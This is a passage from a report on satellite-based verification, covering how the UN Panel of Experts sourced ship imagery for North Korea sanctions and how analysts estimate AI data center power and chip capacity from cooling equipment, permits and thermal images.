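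The Prada was not hard to find either. Satellite images showed it loading coal at Nampo in September and December 2024. Between those two visits, Chinese inspectors examined the ship and recorded 20 deficiencies. Russian inspectors found 65 in November 2025, which were cleared in six days. Port inspections mainly concern safety, and the Chinese inspectors may not have known about the September cargo. But the ship was still calling at Chinese ports in February 2026, two months after its nomination for sanctions went to a committee that includes China.

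## Who supplies the data, and can it be withheld?

The Panel owned no satellites or AIS receivers. Apart from photographs its members took on detained ships, nearly all the images and ship tracks it used came from governments and companies, which could stop supplying them.

### The Panel's suppliers

| Supplier | Home country | What the Panel used |
|---|---|---|
| Windward | Israel | Ship tracks and AIS gaps |
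| IHS Markit | Britain; part of the American company S&P Global since 2022 | Owners, managers, flags and IMO numbers |
| Planet Labs | United States | Satellite images, especially of ports |
| Maxar (now Vantor) | United States | High-resolution satellite images |
| Governments | Usually not named | Satellite images, photographs taken at sea, lists of port calls |

All four companies come from the United States or countries with close ties to it. They also benefit from being cited. Windward says it appears 26 times in the Panel's September 2023 report, including in a figure that pairs its track of a coal ship with Maxar images. It then urges readers to "Implement UN-Approved Technology Today", although the Panel did not approve technology by citing it.

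IHS Markit was the hardest supplier to replace, because nobody else could issue IMO numbers. It could also change its records. On 12 November 2019 it listed the coal ship Fu Xing 12 as broken up, but by 29 January 2020 it had corrected the entry. The UN Panel of Experts noted both dates, but anyone who looked up the ship in February would not have found the version the Panel first cited.

The Panel credited a source for each figure in its reports, so readers can count how many figures each source supplied. The main text of the March 2020 report has 27 maritime figures, counting lettered parts separately.

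| Source credited | Figures |
|---|---|
| Governments, sometimes with maps or other material from the Panel | 21 |
| Windward alone | 3 |
| A government and one or more companies | 2 |
| The Panel alone | 1 |

Governments contributed to 23 of the 27 figures, and companies contributed to five. No figure relies on a commercial satellite image alone, because Planet's images appear only beside a government's. The count excludes the annexes, which include the Panel's own survey of the coal ports, based on Planet's images.

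The Panel's footnotes show a similar dependence on governments. The Panel accused ten tankers of delivering fuel directly to North Korea, and for eight of them it cited only "Member State information" for their latest port calls. It used company data mostly to work out who owned a ship and when the ship had stopped transmitting.

### When a government restricts its companies

American companies need a federal licence to operate imaging satellites, and the government can order them to stop taking or selling images of an area, a power known as shutter control. Industry sources quoted in Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025) said the government had never used it to block sales abroad. But the government has limited access in other ways.

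On 6 March 2025, Ukrainian forces lost access to Maxar images supplied through the United States, a Ukrainian military source told Seyler (2025) of ABC News. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had suspended Ukraine's accounts on a portal it uses to share commercial images with more than 55 partner countries. The US government had already bought these images, and Ukraine could still buy images directly from the companies. On 12 March, a day after talks that ended an American pause in military aid, users confirmed that access was returning, according to *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (Euromaidan Press, 2025).

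The interruption lasted about six days, which is short for an investigation that takes months but long enough to miss a ship's visit to port. The Panel could have lost its source of images for most of its maritime figures in the same way Ukraine did, because governments supplied those images as a favour and no contract obliged them to continue.

The restrictions in 2026 went further because they applied to a company's own customers. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Planet delayed the release of its Middle East images by 96 hours, and in March it extended the delay to 14 days. On 4 April it told customers that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the US government had asked every satellite-image provider to do the same. According to The American Bazaar (2026), Planet's restriction covered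 images from 9 March onward, and the company expected it to last until the war ended.

Planet restored its Middle East images by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But in the autumn the US again tried to get companies to withhold high-resolution images of conflict zones, according to a New York Times report summarised in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026). By 30 November, Planet was again limiting Middle East images at Washington's request, including images of Gaza and southern Lebanon, which help people assess damage to civilian areas (Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról*, 2026).

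The US government says it requested the restriction because Iran could use the images to attack American forces. That is a serious concern, since a recent picture of an airbase shows where the aircraft are parked. But the restriction can also make it harder to investigate what those forces have done. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) begins with the missile that killed about 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. News organisations later reported that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible.

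Washington did not need to use shutter control, because it is the industry's main customer. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reports that the House intelligence committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply images of the same places.

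The Middle East restrictions do not seem to have stopped work on North Korea. James Byrne's briefing to the Security Council in April 2026 still included Planet's March images of the coal ship Peaceful 8. The United States, where Planet and Vantor are based, wanted such ships exposed. It would have a different interest if inspectors wanted images of its own territory, and it would probably have the most sites to declare under an agreement on data centers.

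### When a company changes its terms

Planet's April decision was also a change of company policy, because the American request was voluntary. The company told customers in an email, quoted by The Free Press Journal, that it was "moving to a managed access model". In practice, a subscription no longer guaranteed access to the images. The restriction also covered the previous four weeks, so Planet withheld images of events that had already taken place. An investigator who waits until a ship looks suspicious before buying an image could lose access in the same way.

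A company can also raise its prices or be bought by a competitor. In 2023 the data company Kpler bought MarineTraffic and FleetMon, two of the best-known ship-tracking services, and in 2025 it bought the maritime business of Spire, which collects AIS signals by satellite. These purchases left investigators with fewer independent suppliers, though they do not prove that investigators paid more. Former members of the Panel had already described its budget for images and databases as tight.

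Investigators can protect themselves against a supplier's change of policy by saving the data they use, but their contract has to let them keep the original files and show them to others after the subscription ends. Otherwise they may have only a picture in a report and no way to prove when and where a satellite took it.

### When a coastal state cuts off the signal

AIS data are vulnerable in a different way, because much of the data comes from shore receivers in the country whose waters the ships are in. In late 2021 foreign companies lost most of the signals they had been getting from Chinese shore stations. VesselsValue, a shipping-data company, recorded more than 15 million signals a day from Chinese waters at the October peak and just over one million in early November.

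The drop coincided with a Chinese law on personal information that took effect on 1 November. The law does not mention shipping data, but analysts thought Chinese suppliers might be withholding it as a precaution. MarineTraffic said equipment had been removed from some stations on the orders of the security authorities. China's foreign ministry said it had not closed the stations set up under international agreements. Ships were still transmitting, but foreign customers received far fewer of their signals.

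Satellites could replace only part of the loss. AIS divides each minute into 4,500 time slots across two radio channels. A ship moving at up to 14 knots reports its position six times a minute, so 750 such ships could fill every slot. Ships within radio range of each other take turns, but ships further apart use the same slots, so a satellite receives their messages at the same time and misses some of them. Satellites miss the most messages in crowded waters, such as those around Ningbo and Zhoushan, where investigators most need the data.

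The cut in shore-based AIS signals probably did little to hide North Korean coal ships, since they usually turned off AIS anyway. But it would have made them harder to pick out in an image, because analysts had fewer AIS tracks to rule out the ships around them. The Diplomat's investigation of the Jin Hung 9 also depended on the track of the ship's Chinese partner, the Yun Zhou 9, which might have had gaps with fewer shore signals.

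The Panel could still work with the data that remained, and in 2023 Windward's tracks helped it expose the New Konk's false positions.

### Were the images biased?

The governments that supplied images to the Panel chose where to point their cameras and which pictures to hand over, so a selection of genuine images could still be misleading. If a government photographed a tanker at Nampo ten times and found the dock empty on another forty days, the Panel might see only the ten images of the tanker. It could conclude that the tanker had called at least ten times, but not how often a ship with an AIS gap had gone somewhere else. To work that out, it would have needed every image taken of the port over a fixed period, including those showing no activity.

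The sharpest commercial satellites mostly photograph what customers order, so their images are selective too. Novelly (2026), in *US military bought commercial satellite images of alleged narco airstrips*, reports that the American military has also bought images of China's naval fleet. The United States has disputes with China and led the effort to have the oil cap declared broken. Its orders help determine which places are well covered in the archives that everyone else searches.

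Evidence from two governments may also be less independent than it appears. More than 55 countries can use the portal that Ukraine lost in 2025, so two Member States could have given the Panel the same commercial image, or analyses based on it. There is no evidence that this happened, and many of the Panel's pictures were close-up photographs taken at sea. But the Panel rarely named the governments or said which sensor they had used, so readers cannot rule it out.

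Secrecy also limits what outsiders can check. An original image file normally includes the time and the satellite's position and angle, but the Panel usually published only a small picture with a date and a label. A government may have a good reason to withhold the original, because it could reveal how sharp its cameras are. But China could not examine the original either, and its officials often complained that they had too little information to investigate.

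None of this makes the pictures false. Russia and China had several years to show that an image was fabricated, but their published replies, described earlier, mostly objected to missing details or uncertain quantities. Selection also matters less for proving a single violation than for estimating a total. One good image of a banned transfer is enough to prove that it happened, even if the government took many others that showed nothing.

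### Can anyone repeat the observation?

Once a transfer at sea is over, nobody can photograph it again. An investigator who needs another image can only hope that a second satellite passed over at about the same time and that its operator kept the image. Investigators are much more likely to find another image of activity in port.

The Panel's best example is the sand trade near Haeju. The Panel published a government's image of barges there on 12 May 2019, with two Planet images below it, and gave the coordinates of the main group, which fit within an area about two kilometres across. Anyone with access to Planet's archive could look up that place and date to check where the barges were, without having to trust the unnamed government. The image cannot show what the barges were loading.

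The owners of two tankers provided stronger confirmation by documenting their transfers to the Yun Hong 8, evidence that did not depend on the photographs being accurate. Sierra Leone's own notice to the 1718 Committee included five of the ten tankers accused of direct delivery: the Sen Lin 01, Hokong, Vifine, Tianyou and Unica. That is more confirmation than the Panel's footnotes alone suggest. However, it is unclear how Sierra Leone found out about the deliveries, so it may have relied on the same foreign images.

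The Panel could also observe ships itself when they reached a cooperative port. The only maritime figure credited to the Panel alone shows the DN5505 in South Korea, with traces of coal on its deck.

A recent investigation of the Iran war shows how coarse public images can help check sharper ones from a biased source. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the Washington Post located 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media. The newspaper checked 109 of them against free images from the European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites, and documented damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites. Iran had a strong incentive to choose images of successful strikes, so the total is little evidence of how often its missiles missed. But the newspaper could check for the damage without relying on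 Iran or an American company.

### What could replace the American images?

The table gives approximate best resolutions for some alternatives. A 100-metre hull is typical of the smaller tankers in this trade.

| System | Home | Type | Resolution | Pixels along a 100-metre hull | What it could replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | European Union | Optical, free | 10 m | 10 | Checks for large ships and changes in ports |
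| Sentinel-1 | European Union | Radar, free | 20 m | 5 | Ship counts at night or through cloud |
| GRUS-1 | Japan | Optical | 2.5 m | 40 | PlanetScope's view of ships and open hatches, but less often |
| QPS-SAR | Japan | Radar | 0.5 m | 200 | Measurements of a hull at night or through cloud |
| KOMPSAT-3A | South Korea | Optical | 0.55 m | 182 | SkySat images of hulls and deck layouts |
| SpaceEye-T | South Korea | Optical | 0.25 m | 400 | The sharpest American images |
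| Jilin-1 | China | Optical | 0.5 m | 200 | SkySat images, with a large number of satellites |
| SuperView Neo-1 | China | Optical | 0.3 m | 333 | The sharpest American images |

Sentinel data are the easiest to check because anyone can download the same file. They also remained useful during the 2026 restrictions. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* includes a picture, made from Sentinel data, of an oil-storage fire in Oman on 13 March, a date for which Planet withheld images. But a fire with a long plume of smoke is much easier to see than a ship is to identify. In a Sentinel-2 image, the lengths of the New Konk and the Mouson 328 differ by less than half a pixel. Sentinel-2 also photographs mainly land and coastal waters, so it would miss most transfers in the open sea.

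European images may not be free from American influence either. Kelevitch writes that by 13 July, European authorities had delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after a diplomatic request from Washington. He doesn't name the satellites, so the delay may not have involved Sentinel. Still, it suggests that buying from a European company such as Airbus, whose best images are as sharp as Vantor's, would reduce the risk of images being withheld but not remove it.

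Japanese and South Korean satellites could replace most of what the Panel got from American companies, but investigators who relied on them would still be open to the charge of bias. Both countries joined the group that took over the sanctions monitoring, and South Korea is technically still at war with North Korea.

China would find it harder to dismiss an image from a Chinese company than one from an American company. Chinese commercial satellites could photograph Nampo as well as most American ones can, and matching images from Planet and Jilin-1 would be more convincing than two from American companies. However, the Chinese government could forbid the sale, and it would have the most reason to do so for images of Sansha Bay or the coal piers on the Yangtze. Investigators would do best to use companies in two rival countries, since a government that blocks one company's images usually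 cannot block the other's.

Some governments have bought or built satellites to avoid this dependence. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres, which became fully operational in June 2026. It decides where to point them, but it built them in partnership with a Finnish company. Kelevitch argues that Gulf states have replaced their dependence on Washington with dependence on the countries that supply their satellites and launches.

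Germany is buying guaranteed access. *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (Planet Labs, 2026) describes a contract that gives German civil authorities exclusive use of dedicated satellite capacity and a data platform hosted in Europe. Planet is also preparing to build satellites with a resolution of about 30 centimetres at a Berlin factory that can expand to make 60 a year (Planet Labs). A UN body could sign a similar contract and choose its own targets, but it would still have to find out whether the American government could press the parent company to suspend the service.

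In 1978 France proposed an international agency with its own monitoring satellites. A UN expert group later judged the idea feasible, but the United States and the Soviet Union opposed it. An archive of purchased images would be much cheaper. At an assumed price of $25 per square kilometre, buying daily images of 100 square kilometres around Nampo would cost about $900,000 a year. If the UN kept the original files and let every member inspect them, governments could no longer object that the evidence was secret or that someone had picked only the incriminating days.

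An archive would have no sharp images of places that nobody had thought to photograph. It would also need money and a mandate that no single government could end. The 1718 Committee would be a poor choice to run one because it decides by consensus. The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, could set up an archive by majority vote, but it could not force companies to sell their images or governments to hand over theirs.

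## What do construction and cooling equipment reveal about a data center?

An AI agreement might limit how much computing a developer could use or how much a country could build. To enforce either limit, inspectors would need to know where the computers were and roughly how many existed. The most capable AI models run on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, many of which companies put in very large buildings. States could declare these buildings, and other states could check the list against satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images as one way to verify such agreements and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already has image analysts for nuclear safeguards.

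A data center is in some ways an easier target than a ship. It stays in one place and usually takes more than a year to build, so a few cloudy weeks do little to hinder satellite observation. But its contents are harder to identify from the outside.

### From cleared ground to a running building

The first visible sign is cleared land, which shows up even in free Sentinel-2 images. Builders then lay foundations, put up a steel frame, and add the roof and cladding. Before the roof goes on, analysts may be able to estimate from the foundations how many rows of computer racks the hall will hold. Substations and cooling equipment come later, and then the operator tests and starts the machines.

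A data center's finished shell can look much like a warehouse. The Federation of American Scientists would treat the building as a warehouse if only lorries and loading bays surround it. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that publishes a database of large AI data centers, looks for a combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. The table describes this equipment and the gas turbines that some sites use for their main power supply.

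| Equipment | Appearance from above | What it helps to estimate | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation | A grey lot with transformers and steel frames | Power available from the grid | It may serve other buildings, and in China or the Gulf it may be indoors |
| Gas turbines | Large units in rows, with round exhaust stacks | Power generated on site | Many sites use a distant power plant instead |
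| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans | Peak power | The largest sites increasingly have less backup than they would need at peak |
| Cooling towers | Large blocks with a few wide fans | Heat the site can remove | Other types of cooler can look similar |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with many small fans | Heat the site can remove | The fans are hard to count except in the sharpest images |

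Each cooling-tower fan at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, is 5.5 metres across. That is about half a pixel in a Sentinel-2 image, two pixels in a 3-metre PlanetScope image and 18 pixels in a 30-centimetre image. Analysts can therefore follow the building work with free images, but they have to buy sharper ones to count the fans.

Investigators need other clues to tell whether a finished building is running. Water vapour sometimes condenses above a working cooling tower. Spinning fans can leave coloured "ghosts" in an image, because many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment. Parked cars are weaker evidence, since they show only that people are there. Thermal images and grid data can also help.

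### The Ajman site, 2024 to 2025

In October 2024 Khazna, a data-center developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced a site in Ajman with 20 halls of 5 megawatts (MW) each. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's statements with eight images from May 2024 to November 2025, two from Sentinel-2 and six sharper ones from Google Earth.

The image from 3 May 2024 shows two fenced yards and some storage units near a housing development, with nothing to suggest a data center. On 15 October, Khazna said it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the previous day supports this, showing the outline of the site and a dark line that turned out to be the start of a road.

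Khazna said in a press release on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and one from 22 August shows that part of the eastern end was still bare foundation. The August image is better evidence because it was taken after the press release, while builders could have made progress in the 18 days between the April image and the release. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", as the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges.

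Khazna first said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so the first date was ambitious even before the images showed how much work remained.

This case suited satellite images because the analyst knew where to look and the changes were large. The images showed that a company's account of its progress was probably wrong, but they could not show what computers it would install.

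### How Epoch AI estimates power from cooling equipment

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the operator has to remove so they don't overheat. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that Epoch often has little direct information about a site's power, so cooling is a useful place to start.

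Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the calculation. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans or the floor space that each unit takes up. Epoch has compared these features with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which lets it estimate how much heat each unit can remove. It then calculates:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

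IT power is the electricity used by the computing equipment, excluding cooling. The formula includes an overhead because lights and power supplies also give off heat. Epoch usually estimates the whole site's peak power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for others.

At one building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated their total capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. The two figures agree closely, but this tests only the estimate of cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists each building at 79 MW of IT power, or 38 per cent of the estimated cooling capacity. Spare towers could explain some of the difference. An analyst who assumed that all the towers were needed at once would have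 greatly overestimated the building's IT power.

If cooling capacity is estimated from product specifications alone, the true figure could be half or twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. This range probably overstates the method's accuracy, because Epoch had used the same reference data to tune the model. A further analysis suggests that about 80 per cent of Epoch's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so when the estimate is 100 MW, the true figure should usually be between 71 and 140 MW.

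Mistaking one type of cooler for another can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch applied its cooling-tower model to what turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The resulting estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW) was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller error would have been harder to notice.

### From power to chips

Epoch next estimates how many chips the power could run:

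number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads)

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which covers a site in Texas, lists eight buildings with 103 MW of IT power each. The first building contains Nvidia B200 chips, which draw up to about 1,200 watts each. Including the other equipment in and around the servers, the total is about 1.74 times that, or almost 2,100 watts per chip. Dividing 103 MW by that figure gives about 49,000 chips, close to the 50,000 that Epoch expected in the building.

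Epoch compares chips by expressing their performance in terms of the H100, an older Nvidia chip. A B200 can do about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so the first building has the computing capacity of roughly 125,000 H100s. Epoch's figure is 127,000 for that building and just over a million for all eight.

However, the 103 MW in this calculation came from a figure published by Crusoe, the site's developer, not from counting fans. Epoch had six estimates of each building's total power, some based on cooling equipment, and they ranged from 139 to 190 MW. It chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. Oracle, which owns the chips, later said that six buildings had 618 MW, exactly six times Crusoe's figure. This supports the number in the database, but it is not an independent test of the images.

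If Epoch doesn't know which chips a building contains, it infers them from who owns the building and from estimates of what that company had recently bought. The Omaha site shows how much this matters.

| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | Computing capacity, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
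| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

All five buildings have the same IT power, but Epoch expects the last to have ten times the computing capacity of the first, because Google's chips keep improving. The figures for the last two buildings are forecasts, but capacity nearly tripled between the first building and the third. An inspector who knew a building's exact power could still be badly wrong about its computing capacity. An operator could also put new chips in an old building without obviously changing the outside.

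The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That is still true of the type of chip. Epoch AI's results for power are better than the argument would suggest, but they measure the most power a site could use. Epoch AI says average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of that capacity.

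### What permits and company statements add

Epoch finds many sites through company announcements, news reports and other databases. It then looks for permits, which are often online in the United States. Developers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include the number and size of the generators and blueprints of the site.

Company statements and regulatory filings also help show when a building began operating. At Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in an image from 24 March 2026. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operating, enough for only Buildings 1 and 2. Epoch AI therefore estimated that Buildings 3 and 4 had started by 23 May. Someone with only the March image might have dated them two months too early, although the small number of parked cars suggested that they were not fully running. A Texas regulatory filing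 gave the expected completion date for work on Building 2, and Oracle announced on an earnings call that it had delivered six buildings.

The Federation of American Scientists relied on similar records for its second case study, Colossus, a data center built by Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee. The federation's analyst identified the main hall, three substations, gas turbines and two types of cooling equipment in an Airbus image from 19 October 2025. The local utility had already marked two of the substations on a Google Earth image, with capacities of 8 and 150 MW. The third was about the same size as the 150 MW substation, so the analyst inferred that it had a similar capacity.

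That agreed with the utility's plans, but it was not a blind prediction, because the utility had announced the extra 150 MW in May, before the satellite took the image. The analyst would also have had much less evidence about the third substation without the utility's label on the second.

Epoch AI's early estimates for the whole site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The Federation of American Scientists considered this consistent with the published figure of 300 MW, but a range that wide would fit many large data centers. Epoch's *Colossus 1*, updated in June 2026, gives 340 MW for IT power alone. Cleanview, which tracks data centers and energy projects, believes the site has 300 MW of grid power. If both are right, the site would need another source of power, and an estimate based only on the substations would be too low.

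The clearest conflict with official records was over the number of gas turbines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. Cleanview gives the same two numbers. The photographs came from a flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal charity, not a satellite. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. Twelve were visible in the October satellite image.

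The count of 35 exposed a possible violation because there was a permit to compare it with. Under an international agreement, a state's declaration could serve the same purpose. But a hostile state would not publish generator permits or let campaigners fly over the site, and companies there might say nothing about their chips. Analysts could still observe the cooling equipment but would have fewer ways to correct a mistake.

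### Huawei's Horinger site, 2026

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia, is a harder test. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch searched broadly among AI data centers in China's main hubs and examined several of the largest candidates. The site was not secret. Baxtel's *Huawei*, a page in a commercial directory, lists it among many data centers belonging to China Mobile and China Telecom. Land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony.

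The campus has three zones with almost identical three-storey buildings. In an image from 18 August 2026, many cooling towers and chillers cover the roofs in the South zone. In the North zone, one roof has three towers and a few small chillers, and another has no visible cooling equipment. The equipment had not changed for at least six months, so the difference was probably not just due to delayed installation. AI servers can use more than ten times as much power in the same space as typical servers, and therefore need more cooling, so Cottier and Bye left the North zone out of their estimate.

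This result from the images was useful because the buildings' size and shape would not have distinguished the zones. Huawei's own public documents also helped by indicating that the campus had servers designed mainly for training and running large AI models.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the buildings largely from images. Coloured ghosts on the first building's cooling fans suggest it was running by 11 June 2025, 20 months after land clearing began. The same sign appeared at a second building in May 2026 and a third in August. For the fourth, Epoch used a local government announcement about its completion in September and added three months for the company to install servers.

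The cooling equipment on these four buildings could support an estimated 286 MW of IT power. Epoch applied a reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent for computer racks across the Horinger New Area. That reduces 286 MW to about 217 MW, close to the 216 MW that Epoch expects when all four buildings are running. Epoch estimated that the three buildings already operating had 170 MW.

The occupancy rate is a weak point in the estimate. It covers a district with other operators, so Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier than average. A satellite image of the roofs cannot show how full the buildings are, and a government that wanted to hide computing could publish a low rate.

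Cottier and Bye then inferred the number and type of chips from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They concluded that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips were operating. Together these have the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

They checked the result against Huawei's total estimated sales and found that Horinger would have used about 11 per cent of the 910C chips available by August. That is plausible, but half or twice as many chips would also have been possible.

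The top of the confidence interval is almost four times the bottom. If an agreement allowed 100,000 H100s at one site, this estimate would be too imprecise to show whether Horinger complied. It is precise enough to show that Horinger has far less computing capacity than xAI's second Memphis site, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put at 1,112,000 H100s in August 2026. Even the upper estimate for Horinger is about 13 per cent of that.

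Another campus in Inner Mongolia is closer to what inspectors would face in a secretive country. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists no permits or company disclosures as sources for its timeline of power and computing. Epoch estimated that the campus had 221 MW of power and 123,000 H100s, based on images, its cooling model and assumptions about which chips were available. It could only speculate that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, owned and used the chips.

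That estimate assumes the chips are Huawei's 910C. If the data center used newer Nvidia chips and got as much computing per watt as Abilene does, 221 MW would support the equivalent of about 270,000 H100s. American export controls make that less likely, but analysts could not tell from the cooling towers which chips were inside.

### How much of the world's computing has Epoch found?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) announced a database of 13 American sites, which held about 15 per cent of the AI computing capacity that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. The database, *AI Data Centers*, covered 75 sites on 4 August 2026. By late November it covered 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW.

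Epoch AI estimated that on 3 December 2026 the database covered 46 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch compares the capacity it has found with an estimate based on total chip sales, because it cannot count the sites it has missed.

The data centers Epoch leaves out are not necessarily hidden, because it mostly excludes those that opened before 2024 and gives priority to large ones. Epoch acknowledges that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or existing databases, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as servers use more power in the same space.

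Most sites in the database are in the United States, although Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad to make its coverage more balanced. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports tracking more than 1,000 data centers of all kinds in China, with a total capacity of over 24 GW. It also found that published estimates of China's capacity differed by a factor of 15. If China declared its data centers, other governments would have no agreed total to check the list against.

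## What do heat and electricity use add?

A data center turns almost all its electricity into heat, so thermal images might show how much power it is using, not just how much it could use. The electricity supply is a more direct measure, but outsiders can see only part of it.

A site that uses 100 MW and covers 100,000 square metres would give off an average of 1,000 watts of heat per square metre, day and night. That is about the strength of full sunlight. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this heat "continuous low-grade waste heat" in *Recasting AI Data Centers as Engines for Carbon Removal*. Low-grade heat is not much warmer than its surroundings, which makes it hard to measure from space.

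### Why the roof stays cool

A satellite would find the building easily if all that heat had to escape through the roof. Masley, a blogger who has written about data centers and heat, notes that in a light breeze an outdoor surface loses at least 10 to 15 watts per square metre for each degree Celsius it warms. To shed 1,000 watts per square metre, the roof would have to be about 67 to 100°C hotter than usual.

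Very little heat gets through a well-insulated roof. If the data hall is 20°C warmer than the air outside, about 4 watts per square metre might leak out, which would warm the roof by less than half a degree. The cooling equipment removes the rest of the heat.

Much of a data center's heat leaves in moving air. Gizmodo's *Data centers can make neighborhoods up to 4 degrees hotter* describes exhaust air 8 to 14°C warmer than its surroundings. If the exhaust is 10°C warmer, the fans have to move about 10 tons of air a second to remove 100 MW of heat. Air is almost transparent at the wavelengths that thermal cameras use to view the ground, so the camera mainly records the fans and their casings. Cooling towers also make the heat harder to detect, because they remove it by evaporating water. Evaporating about 41 litres a second absorbs 100 MW, and the outside of the tower can stay close to the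 temperature of the air.

Two sites that use the same amount of power can have very different surface temperatures, and one site's surface temperature can change from day to day with the weather.

Researchers at the US Department of Energy's Savannah River National Laboratory have tried to use images of cooling towers to estimate how much heat the towers release. Suspected nuclear-weapons programmes use such towers too. For the *2004 Savannah River Cooling Tower Collection*, the researchers took thermal images from helicopters and measured humidity, wind, water temperatures and the speed of the air leaving the fans. An analyst with only a satellite image would have to guess several of those figures.

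The heat carried by the exhaust is proportional to its temperature above the surrounding air, so small temperature errors can greatly change the heat estimate. If the true difference is 10°C, an error of 5°C changes the estimate by half. In *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers*, Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues (2009) found that their model could correct temperatures read from thermal images by about 1 to 9°C.

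Visible plumes of water droplets from cooling towers may be a better guide to heat output. Sobecki (2023), in *Assessment of mechanical draft cooling tower thermal emissions*, estimated heat output from pictures of plumes, with an average error of 6 to 12 per cent against observed power. But towers make visible plumes only in suitable weather, and air-cooled chillers do not make them.

### Night images and small pixels

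By day, the sun heats every roof. Masley estimates that buildings are 20 to 35°C hotter than grass on a sunny day, so an empty warehouse can look as hot as a working data center. At night the warehouse cools while the data center's equipment stays warm. Concrete and asphalt give off stored heat for hours after sunset, so images are best taken shortly before dawn. Analysts can then compare the site with its neighbours, or with an image from before the site opened.

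They also need pixels small enough to separate the equipment from the roof. The table gives approximate figures for the 100,000-square-metre site.

| System | Resolution | Pixels covering the site |
|---|---|---|
| MODIS (United States, free) | 1 km | 0.1 |
| Sentinel-3 (European Union, free) | 1 km | 0.1 |
| VIIRS (United States, free) | 375 m | 0.7 |
| Landsat 8 and 9 (United States, free) | 100 m | 10 |
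| ECOSTRESS (United States, free) | 70 m | 20 |
| HotSat-2 (SatVu, commercial) | 3.5 m | 8,200 |

A bank of chillers covering 200 square metres fills 2 per cent of a Landsat pixel. If the chillers are 10°C warmer than the rest of the pixel, they raise its average temperature by 0.2°C, which an analyst could easily mistake for a difference in roofing material. Landsat also passes in the morning and takes night images only on request, so most of its archive shows sunlit roofs. In a HotSat-2 image, the same chillers cover about 16 pixels.

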